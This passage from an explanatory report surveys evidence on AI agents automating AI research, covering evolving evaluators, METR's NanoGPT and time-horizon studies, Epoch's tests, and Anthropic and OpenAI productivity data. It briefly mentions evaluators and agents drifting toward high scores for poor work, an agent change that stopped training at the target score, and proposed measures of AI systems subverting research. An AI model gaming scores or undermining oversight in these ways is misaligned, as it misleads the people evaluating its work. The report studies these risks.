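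If old scores weren't erased, an agent could stay on top because of marks from a lenient evaluator that the system no longer uses. Erasing scores costs money because the new evaluator has to judge the old work again, so each epoch is longer than the last. If each lasts until the total number of evaluations has doubled, a search with 1,000 evaluations needs at most 2,000 more for rescoring. Rescoring everything after every evaluation would take about 500,000.

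Iacob and colleagues compared this method with a similar search in which the evaluator never changed. One comparison used DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software-engineering tasks. Both searches had access to the benchmark's own tests, but the Red Queen search also developed a code reviewer. The agents used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which can spend more or less effort on reasoning. The table gives the share of unseen tasks that each harness solved.

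| Reasoning effort | Simple standard harness | Search with a fixed evaluator | Red Queen search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 68.8% | 75.0% | 82.1% |
| Medium | 76.8% | 78.6% | 85.7% |
| High | 83.0% | 82.1% | 85.7% |

With the same amount of computation, the two searches did about equally well at first. The search with the fixed evaluator then found no better agent for the rest of its run, while the search with the changing evaluator kept improving. This supports the idea that a changing evaluator can postpone a plateau. But the new harness's advantage over the standard one falls from 13.3 points at low effort to 2.7 at high effort. Much of what the search discovered seems to have the same effect as letting the model think for longer, so combining the two gives less than the sum of their separate gains.

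On Polyglot, the Red Queen search reached 71.7%, compared with 69.9% for the fixed evaluator, and used 1.35 to 1.72 times fewer tokens. One reason for the saving is that 90% of the accepted changes were to code that the programmer and reviewer shared, so a single change could improve both.

The method could be more valuable where no automatic test exists. Iacob and colleagues had agents write scientific papers for other AI agents to review. With roughly the same search budget, a panel of four AI reviewers accepted 38.8% of the papers from the Red Queen writer and 21.8% of those from the fixed-evaluator search. After about five times as much searching, the figure was 40.5%. These rates depend heavily on the reviewer, since one accepted 5% of the best writer's papers and another accepted 86%. No human reviewed the papers. The results show that the writer got better at satisfying a varied panel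 of AI reviewers, but not whether the science improved.

The results for olympiad-style proofs were more modest. The best Red Queen prover averaged 4.33 points out of 7, compared with 3.73 for the fixed-evaluator search and 4.07 for a human-designed prover. One of the graders came from the Red Queen search. Without that grader's scores, the Red Queen prover averaged 4.03 and the human-designed prover 4.08. The human-designed prover also earned full marks more often, on 55% of its proofs compared with 48% for the Red Queen prover.

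The evaluators improved too. The evolved proof grader was more accurate than the best one from the fixed search, and finding it cost a third as much. In a separate experiment on reviewing papers, using Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3 Ultra alongside GPT-5.5 came close to the performance of GPT-5.5 alone at about a thirteenth of the search cost. Switching to a cheaper model is a one-time saving, though. The Cambridge team calls the work preliminary and says longer searches are needed to find out how far the method can go.

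The evaluator changes over time, but it must agree with trusted examples, which are people's decisions about papers, proofs and software changes, or the results of running code. This keeps its scores tied to the agents' real ability. Without this check, the evaluator and the agents could drift together towards high scores for poor work. Measurement error means a replacement can still be less accurate than the evaluator it replaces. If each evaluator's measured accuracy is within two percentage points of its true accuracy, the replacement can be at most four points worse.

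The evaluator that judges the agents changes, but the system tests the evaluator itself on the same trusted examples in every epoch. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that these examples may limit how good the evaluator can become. So after replacing a paper reviewer, their system also collected the AI-written papers that the old reviewer had accepted and rewarded new reviewers for rejecting them.

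The pressure corrected a bias. Reviewers from the fixed-evaluator search had accepted AI-written papers at 1.4 to 1.9 times the rate of human ones. The new reviewer accepted both at similar rates and still agreed with 80% of the human decisions, though it was less accurate overall than the more lenient reviewer. But this counts as a correction only if the AI-written papers deserved rejection. If agents began to write better papers than people do, the same reward would train reviewers to reject good work, and checking them against past decisions about human papers would not reveal the mistake.

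## Tests of AI agents on AI research problems

The self-modifying agents in those experiments rewrote small programs around a model that never changed. AI research also includes finding better ways to train the model, and whether people remain a bottleneck depends on how much of that work agents can do. Several groups have given agents real research problems and compared their results with people's. Some also recorded how much more the agents achieved with larger budgets.

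### The NanoGPT speed record

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contestants can change almost anything about the training method, but they must all use the same eight chips and reach the same level of performance. Between May 2024 and April 2026, 38 contributors set 82 records and cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. According to METR (2026), contests like this are useful evidence because they let researchers compare agents' progress with human progress on the same problem.

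In July METR (2026) used the speedrun to try out a measure called the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. Agents tend to do better than people on a small budget and worse on a large one, so a higher horizon means a more useful agent. The budget covers the cost of running the model and the chips for experiments.

METR first estimated how much human labor it takes to speed up training by 1%. Two leading contributors recalled spending an average of 24 hours on each of six records, which together sped up training by 9.8%. That is about 14 hours for each 1%. A language model estimated 10 hours from the code and discussions for all the recent records, but it had underestimated the six records that the contributors described. After correcting for this, METR settled on 16 hours, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour. The true figure may well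 be higher, because one contributor reported about 500 hours of background thinking and discussion over a year, which would add 28 hours to each of that person's 18 records.

METR then let six models work alone, starting from a March 2026 record with a training time of about 86 seconds. Each agent had 32 chips and could spend up to $10,000 over five days. Training times vary by chance, so METR re-ran the agents' best solutions many times. The re-runs showed that the apparent progress of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 was noise. The other four models had expenditure horizons of $600 to $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 made the largest real improvement, about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 managed about 1%.

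GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 stopped finding improvements after spending very little. The newer models kept finding them after spending thousands of dollars, but each doubling of the budget brought only about the same gain as the one before. This pattern eventually makes an agent poor value compared with people. Suppose, for example, that an agent finds nothing with its first $250 and then gains 0.5% with every doubling of its budget, while people can always gain 1% for $2,500.

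| Agent's budget | Further gain | Agent's cost per 1% | People's cost per 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $250 to $500 | 0.5% | $500 | $2,500 |
| $500 to $1,000 | 0.5% | $1,000 | $2,500 |
| $1,000 to $2,000 | 0.5% | $2,000 | $2,500 |
| $2,000 to $4,000 | 0.5% | $4,000 | $2,500 |

This agent's expenditure horizon is about $5,600, the budget at which its total gain equals what people would have achieved. But a company should hand the work back to people after about $1,800, when an extra dollar spent on the agent starts to produce less gain than one spent on people.

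The horizons depend heavily on the estimated cost of human work. If people could gain 1% for $1,000, Opus 4.8's horizon would fall from $3,300 to $120, and if they needed $10,000, it would rise to $14,400. The ranking of the models is less sensitive to this estimate. METR's harness was wasteful, since experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs, but METR thinks a cheaper harness would not have raised the largest speed-up by much.

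By contrast, the two human contributors METR interviewed had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on chips across all their records, and one said that ideas were the bottleneck, not computing power. This is some evidence that experiments don't limit research, but only for a model that trains in two minutes. Testing a change to a frontier model's pretraining can cost millions of dollars in computing power.

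Some of the agents' gains would also be hard to use. The contest's maintainer judged about 70% of the ideas from Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 acceptable, but those ideas accounted for only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's. The maintainer's favourite was GPT-5.5's redesign of how training data reach the chips, which the agent found by timing the steps of its own training runs. The rejected changes included one that stopped training as soon as the model reached the target score. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants, mostly different combinations of a few settings. Such tuning is less likely to help with other models than the changes to network design that people often contribute.

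METR concludes that agents working alone had so far made little difference to the speedrun. The best horizon was about 1% of the roughly $250,000 of human labour behind all the records. The test may understate what agents can do, because earlier agents had already contributed to the starting record and may have taken some of the easy gains. It also leaves out people and agents working together, and companies have since released stronger models.

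Surprisingly, each 1% improvement by human contributors kept costing about the same while the training time halved from three minutes to one and a half. In Jones's equation, that puts β close to zero, meaning that ideas were hardly getting harder to find. If this held generally, r would be far above 1, but METR doubts that it holds over a wider range. Before record 19, each 1% had cost only about $200, a twelfth of the later cost, but those contributors were mostly borrowing known techniques, and the figure excludes the cost of inventing them.

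### Why running the agent twice does not help much

If an agent can beat a person on a budget of $1,000, a company might hope to run it a hundred times and get a hundred times the benefit. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, explain why this would not work. They compare an algorithm to a tree and its possible improvements to apples. People can reach all the apples. A robot is cheaper and faster but can reach only the low ones. The share of apples left on the tree is

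q·e^(−h−g) + (1 − q)·e^(−h)

where q is the share of apples within the robot's reach, h is the amount of searching that people have done, and g is the amount that the robot has done. The part with q counts the low apples, which both can pick. The rest of the formula counts the high apples, and g does not appear there because the robot cannot reach them.

The next table uses invented numbers. The robot can reach 30% of the apples, and one unit of money buys five times as much searching from the robot (0.5) as from people (0.1).

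| Budget | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apples picked by people alone | 9.5% | 18% | 33% | 55% | 80% |
| Apples picked by the robot alone | 12% | 19% | 26% | 29% | 30% |

The robot is ahead at first, but people catch up at a budget of about 2.3, the robot's expenditure horizon. With another 2.3, the robot would pick only 6.5 percentage points more, whereas people would pick another 16. So one agent can match one person even though two agents can't match two people.

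In most growth models, better AI makes research permanently faster. In the apple-picking model with a fixed reach, a new generation of agents instead produces a one-time jump, and then progress returns to the human rate until a more capable generation arrives. Real progress would look smoother than this, because companies release models often and human discoveries open up new work for agents.

Reports from early 2026 are consistent with this. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent work for about two days on improving the training of a small language model. It tried around 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, which together cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by about 11%. Karpathy had missed these improvements but did not consider them groundbreaking, and many were adjustments to settings. In the NanoGPT contest, two early contributions from AI systems each cut training time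 by about 1%. Muon, a method people invented for the same contest, cut it by 21%, and developers have since used it in models with up to a trillion weights.

Cunningham and Shetty estimate that agents working on their own at that time could add from about a week of professional work to about a month, on what they call a very loose reading of the evidence. They expect the amount to vary with the type of research. Agents can find many improvements to prompts and harnesses because these are cheap to test. In pretraining, it is expensive to learn whether a change works at scale, so agents may be unable to find as many of the possible improvements.

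METR's later results support the claim that agents start fast and fall behind, but they don't show that the agents' gains have a limit. In the apple-picking model, the robot's gains approach a fixed limit. The newest agents on NanoGPT were still gaining roughly the same amount with each doubling of their budget, and their gains would have no limit if that continued. The runs were too short to tell these patterns apart. The apple-picking model also assumes that finding one improvement never makes another easier to find, and it leaves out the computing power that experiments need.

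### Longer tasks with checkable answers

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of how much work agents can do, and Tadepalli used it to estimate how fast AI takes over research tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that researchers estimate how long each task takes a human expert, then fit a curve relating a model's chance of success to that time. The horizon is the task length at which the model has a 50% chance of success, so a model that succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of eight-hour tasks and 20% of 64-hour tasks has a horizon of eight hours. Those eight hours are the time a human expert would need, not how long the model can work alone. When a model solves a task, it is usually much faster than a person.

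*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measure in November with new, harder tasks. The best public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, up from about an hour in March 2025. The horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, which is roughly tenfold growth a year. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people who had tried them.

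The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis while allowing for errors in the human completion times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The trend could still be biased if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, because those tasks would look shorter than they are for a typical expert.

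Even a perfectly measured horizon could not show that AI progress was sustaining itself, because companies were adding chips and staff throughout the period. Faster growth could also come from training aimed at tasks similar to those in the tests. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up in three of the measures it examined, concentrated in programming and mathematics, where companies can use automatic checks for reinforcement learning. Progress on WeirdML V2, a test without external tools, had not accelerated in the same way, although there was too little data from earlier models to be sure.

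Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what agents can do in real research, because benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a program can grade as pass or fail. The gap does seem large. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), in October agents succeeded on only 46% of research tasks at OpenAI that would take a person two to four hours. That suggests a 50% horizon of a few hours, about a tenth of METR's highest figure of 27 hours. The two measurements use different tasks and models, so the exact ratio means little, but a growth model that applied the 27-hour figure to all research would probably exaggerate how much of the work AI has taken over.

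### Research without an answer key

METR's update also included tasks that require judgement, and the models did worse on these. One task was to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on a report in MIT Technology Review. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on hard-to-score tasks.

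The failure to design evaluations matters especially for self-improvement because Chen and colleagues' survey identified a reliable evaluator as the bottleneck in every kind of loop. A system that cannot write good evaluations depends on people for the new tests it needs to widen the range of skills it trains, however well it performs on existing ones. The result does not rule out loops that stay within checkable subjects, though, because designing an evaluation for a human expert is harder than writing another programming exercise with an automatic check.

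Epoch AI studies trends in AI and does not train large models, but its work includes planning research projects, drafting short research articles and graphic design. In October it gave six models 11 such tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch graded the results by the standards it applies to its employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%.

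Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65%, while Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings.

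An agent can therefore score 82% and have a success rate of zero. The score measures how much of the grading scheme an answer satisfies. A research article that meets most of the requirements but misses its main finding may be useless, or it could save a human researcher many hours, depending on whether the researcher can fix the missing part quickly or has to start again.

The models also preferred their own output to better work by people. In a loop where the same model proposes changes and judges them, that preference would lead it to keep inferior ideas. The same weakness made R-Zero's labels unreliable, but there the model was judging answers to mathematics questions, not whole pieces of work.

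A more demanding test would give agents the research questions behind unpublished papers and ask the human authors to judge what the agents wrote. The answers would not be in the agents' training data. This test would cover much more of a researcher's job than a speed record does, including deciding what to try and when the evidence is good enough.

Even then, people would choose the problem, as they did in METR's and Epoch's tests. A researcher at an AI company also has to decide which questions to use scarce chips on, and it may take months to learn whether the decision was right. None of the scores directly measures how well an agent would make such decisions.

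### From one generation to the next

Cunningham and Shetty extend their model to a loop in which each generation of agents finds every improvement within its reach, and those improvements extend the reach of the next generation. With human effort held fixed, progress sustains itself only if there are enough improvements just beyond the current agents' reach.

Suppose a new robot is one metre taller than the last, and each apple it picks makes its successor 12 centimetres taller. If the extra metre contains ten apples, the successor gains 1.2 metres, and each generation gains more than the one before as long as the apples stay that dense. If the metre contains only six, the successor gains 72 centimetres and the gains begin to shrink. A loop could start in a dense part of the tree and stall in a sparse one, and people might then have to pick the higher apples to restart it.

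In this model, progress can sustain itself while the robot is still shorter than a person, so full automation is not necessary. It is not sufficient either, because a robot as tall as a person would stall if few apples hung just above its reach. Cunningham and Shetty offer this version only as a proof of concept, and nobody has measured how many improvements lie just beyond the reach of today's agents.

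Most of the gains in these tests did not improve the agents that made them. NanoGPT and Karpathy's project trained small models that played no part in running the agents. AlphaEvolve, Google's coding agent, came closer to improving itself because it runs on the company's Gemini models. According to figures that Cunningham and Shetty cite, it made an important program for training Gemini 23% faster and found a better scheduling rule that recovered 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing power. Both savings could help Google build the next Gemini, which could in turn power a better AlphaEvolve. But the program is only one part of training, and the figures do not show whether these savings led to a later AlphaEvolve that found larger improvements.

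A short test with a fixed score measures how far one generation of agents can get. If an agent's gains flatten after $5,000 of spending, we can infer that spending more on the same agent is a poor investment, but not that the whole loop will saturate, because a better model might find improvements that this one missed. Larger gains from every new model also wouldn't show that the loop sustains itself, since people or extra chips might have made the new models better.

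To tell these explanations apart, a developer could train a successor using only the improvements that agents had found, with the same chips and no new human ideas, and then give both generations the same new research problem. The comparison would have to continue for several generations, because the first successor might benefit from an unusually large number of easy improvements. For a frontier model, each generation would require an expensive training run.

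Even choosing the problem is difficult. When METR started agents from an old record in the NanoGPT contest, it found signs that the models' training data included later solutions. Starting from a recent record avoids this, but that record may already include the easy improvements that earlier agents found. A company may also have trained its model on the contest, which would make the agent look better at new research than it is.

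The expenditure horizon will stop working as a measure if agents improve enough. It exists only while returns to agents fall faster than returns to people, so that the two curves cross. METR expects that at some point returns to agents will no longer fall faster. If that happened across all of frontier AI research, many definitions would count the research as automated. Researchers would then need to measure how much progress each extra dollar of agent labour buys, which is close to the quantity used in the growth models to determine whether automated research would accelerate.

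## Measurements inside AI companies

In tests like METR's and Epoch's, outsiders choose the problem and the scoring. Companies can also observe their own researchers using agents every day, and in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published some of their data. Their figures cover several steps of the loop: how much of the work agents do, how often the agents succeed, how much more the staff produce, and how quickly the next models improve.

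### Code, experiments and decisions at Anthropic

Claude wrote only a few per cent of the code that Anthropic merged before the company launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. By May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80%. Anthropic counts only lines that reach production, and its leaders put the share at 90% or more when they include scripts and experimental code. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) cites a figure that AI generates half of Google's new code.

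The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended tasks rose from 26% to 76% in the six months to May 2026. Another Claude model graded the sessions in which Claude worked on these tasks, and counted one as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. A model may grade work like its own too generously. Engineers also hand over different tasks as they learn what an agent can do, so the rise may not come entirely from greater ability.

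A fixed task avoids that second problem. With every release, Anthropic gives Claude code that trains a small model and asks it to make the code faster while still passing the same checks. The average speed-up rose from about threefold with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to about 52-fold with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. The speed-up depends on how wasteful the starting code is, so real training runs are unlikely to see gains close to 52-fold.

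Anthropic also looked for signs of research judgement. It took 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction, showed Claude only the work up to that point, and asked what to do next. A second Claude model, which could see how the session ended, compared Claude's suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred Claude's suggestion 51% of the time for Opus 4.5 and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview.

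But these were moments when the person had chosen badly. At 127 moments when the person had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. If a researcher's decisions were an even mix of the two kinds, Claude would win about 42% of the time, though nobody has measured the real mix. A model that is worse on average can still give a useful second opinion if the researcher can tell which suggestion is better. However, the judge made that comparison with hindsight, which a researcher would not have.

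In another experiment, Claude agents ran a whole project on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as if it had been trained on correct answers. Two people reached 23% in about a week. The agents reached 97% in 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of computing power. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

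None of this meant that Claude could replace the staff. In June 2026 Anthropic judged its Mythos 5 model "well below" its human engineers at automated AI research and development. By September the company was reporting that Claude "leads" 26% of this work (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The 26% is a share of the work, and the projects Claude leads may contribute more or less to progress than the ones people lead.

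### Agents at OpenAI

OpenAI has published more about how heavily its researchers use agents. Its *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the July announcement of a new family of models, reports that the share of research computing power spent on running coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. A share cannot exceed 100%, so it must have started at 1% or less. It could have gone from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.5% to 50%, which would mean very different things for the loop.

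OpenAI reported in September that, by mid-August, agents in its research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. That is nearly 25 hours, or about one agent running round the clock for each person at work. Before June, agents ran for fewer total hours than people worked. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and a researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, those amounts come to more than $150,000 and $1.75 million.

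Hours of running time are a poor measure of how much agents achieve. Their success rates generally rose between January and July, but more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Agents did much more troubleshooting and monitoring of training runs than before, while high-level planning remained a minimal part of their output. One team stopped holding office hours for researchers with technical problems after attendance fell. This looks like the fast, cheap junior labour that some researchers expected, with people still making the senior decisions.

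The number of experiments per researcher at OpenAI reached a record in August, but the company's computing power had also grown, so agents may not have caused the increase. New security rules that month cut the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on OpenAI's Astra models by 59% in a week. Allocation to other models rose by 17%, which made up for about 85% of the cut. This suggests that researchers had more ideas for using chips than chips available.

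OpenAI also combines several tests based on real research tasks into an "RSI Index". The table compares the previous model, GPT-5.5, with the flagship GPT-5.6 Sol and the cheaper GPT-5.6 Terra.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging OpenAI's research | 50.0% | 67.8% | 68.3% |
| Writing kernels | 29.3% | 49.2% | 61.1% |
| NanoGPT | 2.7% | 14.5% | 9.7% |
| Further training of another model | 38.8% | 51.5% | 50.3% |
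| RSI Index | 41.7% | 56.3% | 57.9% |

The models were clearly getting better at research tasks, but there is no way to convert a 16-point rise into a speed-up. A model that solves 68% of debugging problems instead of 50% may save little time if the problems it still fails take people the longest.

### Savings in kernels and data centres

Some AI systems have already made themselves cheaper to run. AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule recovered 0.7% of Google's computing power. That is worth a great deal of money, but doubling the company's computing power would take about 100 such savings, and a scheduler can only recover capacity that would otherwise be wasted. AlphaEvolve also made a kernel used in training Gemini 23% faster. If that kernel takes up a tenth of the training time, the speedup shortens training by only about 2%.

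GPT-5.6 Sol made larger improvements to its own efficiency. According to OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026), it rewrote the kernels that run the model, which helped cut the cost of serving it by 20%. It also ran hundreds of experiments on its draft model, a small network that guesses the next few tokens for the large one to check. These experiments raised the efficiency of text generation by more than 15%.

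If the two savings are independent, the same budget now buys about 1.44 times as much output, since 1.15 / 0.8 = 1.44. That is roughly half a doubling of efficiency, and some of the extra output can go to agents that do more research. Like those from other kernel work, these savings come quickly but have a low limit. A draft model, for example, cannot do better than guess every token correctly. New chips and model designs make further savings possible, but another part of the loop has to produce those chips and designs.

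### Why code and self-reports overstate progress

Anthropic says the eightfold rise in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. One reason is that when labour is abundant, some of it goes to less valuable work. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic cites this as an example of work that would not otherwise have happened. But if the company would never have assigned an engineer to the fixes for four years, they were probably worth less to it than four years of an engineer's time.

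Asking staff about their productivity comes closer to measuring what matters. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. The question covered only projects they would have worked on anyway, which excludes most of the extra, low-value work. The answers still depended on people's guesses about how long the work would have taken without AI.

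Such guesses can be badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 METR study in which AI reduced the productivity of experienced open-source developers. Anthropic cites METR's research as evidence that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them, and expects the true gain in March was somewhat below fourfold. Technical workers surveyed by METR in 2026 reported gains of 1.4-fold to twofold. This does not contradict the 2025 study, because the tools had improved and the workers were different. Anthropic's fourfold figure may be higher than the survey's because its models are better or its staff are more optimistic.

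The fourfold figure leaves out the chips needed for experiments, so even if it is accurate, it would not mean fourfold progress. OpenAI expects that computing power may become more of a limit as other bottlenecks disappear.

### Estimating the strength of the loop

Cunningham and colleagues used the fourfold figure to estimate whether the loop sustains its own acceleration. In their analysis, it does if the product of three numbers is greater than one: the returns to research, how strongly research effort responds to capability, and how strongly capability responds to efficiency.

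They put the returns to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort had each been roughly tripling every year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. The response of capability to efficiency is about 6.5, which means that each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points. The remaining number, x, is the proportional rise in research effort from one extra point, so the condition is

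1 × x × 6.5 > 1, or x > 0.15

With returns of 1, efficiency keeps growing at a steady rate only if research effort doubles whenever efficiency does. Doubling efficiency adds 4.5 points, so those points must at least double research effort. Each point therefore has to raise research effort by at least 15%.

To estimate the actual response, Cunningham and colleagues start with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had not established that AI helped engineers at all. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If research productivity quadrupled over those 16 points, then

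x = ln 4 / 16 = 1.39 / 16 = 0.087

where ln is the natural logarithm, which spreads a compounding gain evenly over the points. This is about 9% per point, so the three numbers multiply to 0.56, well short of one. To reach the threshold, productivity would have had to rise about 12-fold over the same 16 points.

The response of research effort is the weakest input, and Cunningham and colleagues say they have almost no evidence for it. The fourfold figure is self-reported by people using Mythos Preview, while the 16-point gap is between two other models. The figure also covers only labour productivity. If labour makes up half of research effort, a fourfold gain in its productivity only doubles total effort, and the estimate falls to about 4% per point, which makes the loop look weaker.

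The returns to research are uncertain, which could move the result in either direction. In the next table, research effort always grows threefold a year, while efficiency growth varies across published estimates.

| Growth in efficiency per year | Returns to research | Rise in research effort needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1.00 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 13% |
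| 10-fold | 2.10 | 7% |

With tenfold growth, the 9% estimate would already be above the threshold. The figure of 6.5 is firmer, but it comes from comparing models trained with different amounts of computing power. It applies to algorithms only if a better algorithm raises capability as much as an equivalent increase in computing power, which Gundlach and colleagues have called into question.

A second way to estimate x is to multiply the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers by how much one ECI point improves the work of each. Studies from 2023 or earlier put that improvement at 15–30%, which may be too low for today's agents. At 30%, AI researchers would have to account for just over half of all research spending for x to reach the threshold, and at 15% even the whole budget would not be enough. The method also implies that x should rise as companies spend more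 of their budgets on agents.

Cunningham and colleagues expect x to be rising. They note that going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If most of the gain came from the last few points, an average over all 16 understates the current response.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

New evidence came out in November, after METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's records and interviewing about 15 of its employees. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025, Anthropic's models had gained points on the company's own version of the ECI 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, though other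 factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when the comparison includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers.

If capability growth did accelerate 1.9-fold, algorithmic progress may have accelerated by more than that, because capability also grows with training compute. Suppose Anthropic's training compute kept growing 4.5-fold a year, about the long-run rate for the field, and its algorithms used to improve threefold a year. Compute then contributed 2.2 doublings a year and algorithms 1.6, for a total of 3.8. If compute growth stayed the same, a 1.9-fold faster total would require about 5 doublings a year from algorithms, roughly three times the old rate. A 1.4-fold acceleration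 would require about 3.1, roughly twice the old rate.

Employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what staff had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. For the loop to be above the threshold, a doubling of research effort has to come from a gain of 4.5 points or fewer, so the newer model would have to score less than 4.5 points above Mythos 5. Anthropic's models had previously gained about a point a month, so the reports, taken at face value, put the loop near the threshold. If labour is only half of research effort, the gap between the two models would have to be less than about 2.3 points.

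METR's finding does not by itself show self-sustaining acceleration. It rules out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but companies have also been adding chips for experiments and for running agents. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR as concluding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training by itself, but that development could by default accelerate further.

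### What outsiders cannot see

METR saw no significant bottlenecks that would stop the acceleration over the next year, but readers cannot check its reasoning because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as the blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. Public models also don't show the full acceleration. The estimate rose from about 1.7-fold to 1.9-fold when it included Anthropic's newest internal models.

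Most companies have disclosed much less. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) found no systematic reporting on how much research AI has automated, how much computing power goes to AI-directed experiments, or how far model improvements trace back to ideas from AI. They add that no system disclosed so far sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors.

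Cunningham and colleagues list data that companies could feasibly publish, and several items would replace guesses in their calibration.

| Data | What it would help to estimate |
|---|---|
| Computing power used to train models since 2024 | Growth in algorithmic efficiency |
| Numbers of researchers and engineers, separate from other staff | Growth in research effort |
| Spending on experiments, by research area | Whether chips limit automated research |
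| Spending on running AI for research | The AI share of research effort |
| Share of technical advances that AI produced | AI's direct contribution to progress |

They also ask for randomised trials that measure how much a more capable model raises people's productivity. A trial with models one point apart would have to distinguish a 9% gain from a 15% gain, which would be hard. With models ten points apart, the same rates would multiply productivity by 2.4 and 4.7, so a much smaller trial could distinguish them. The trial would have to measure completed research, because counting code would repeat the problems of the existing figures.

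Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures, some of which overlap with this list. Companies could easily report the number of researchers, how they divide their computing power between activities, and the share of research spending that goes to computing power. The spending share could rise with automation, but it would also rise if companies ran bigger experiments, so it is more informative alongside the other two. Software that tracks how researchers spend their time would take more work and raise privacy concerns, but it could show whether people were moving from writing code to checking it.

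The other measures that Chan and colleagues propose concern human control, such as how much AI takes part in high-stakes decisions, how many defects get past reviewers, and how often AI systems try to subvert the research process. These matter because AI's share of research effort could rise either because agents are doing better work or because nobody has time to check them. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report the most sensitive data confidentially to governments, which could publish totals for the whole industry.

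## Expert surveys and forecasts

Companies keep most of that data private, so predictions about how the loop will develop rely partly on judgement. Researchers have collected informed opinions through interviews and a small survey, and several well-known forecasters have published their own. The answers are hard to compare because some predict when AI will be able to do all AI research, while others predict a great acceleration in progress.

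### Interviews with 25 researchers

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They had invited 182, and the interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Eleven of the 25 worked or had worked at a leading AI company, nine were academics, and five came from elsewhere in industry or from nonprofits.

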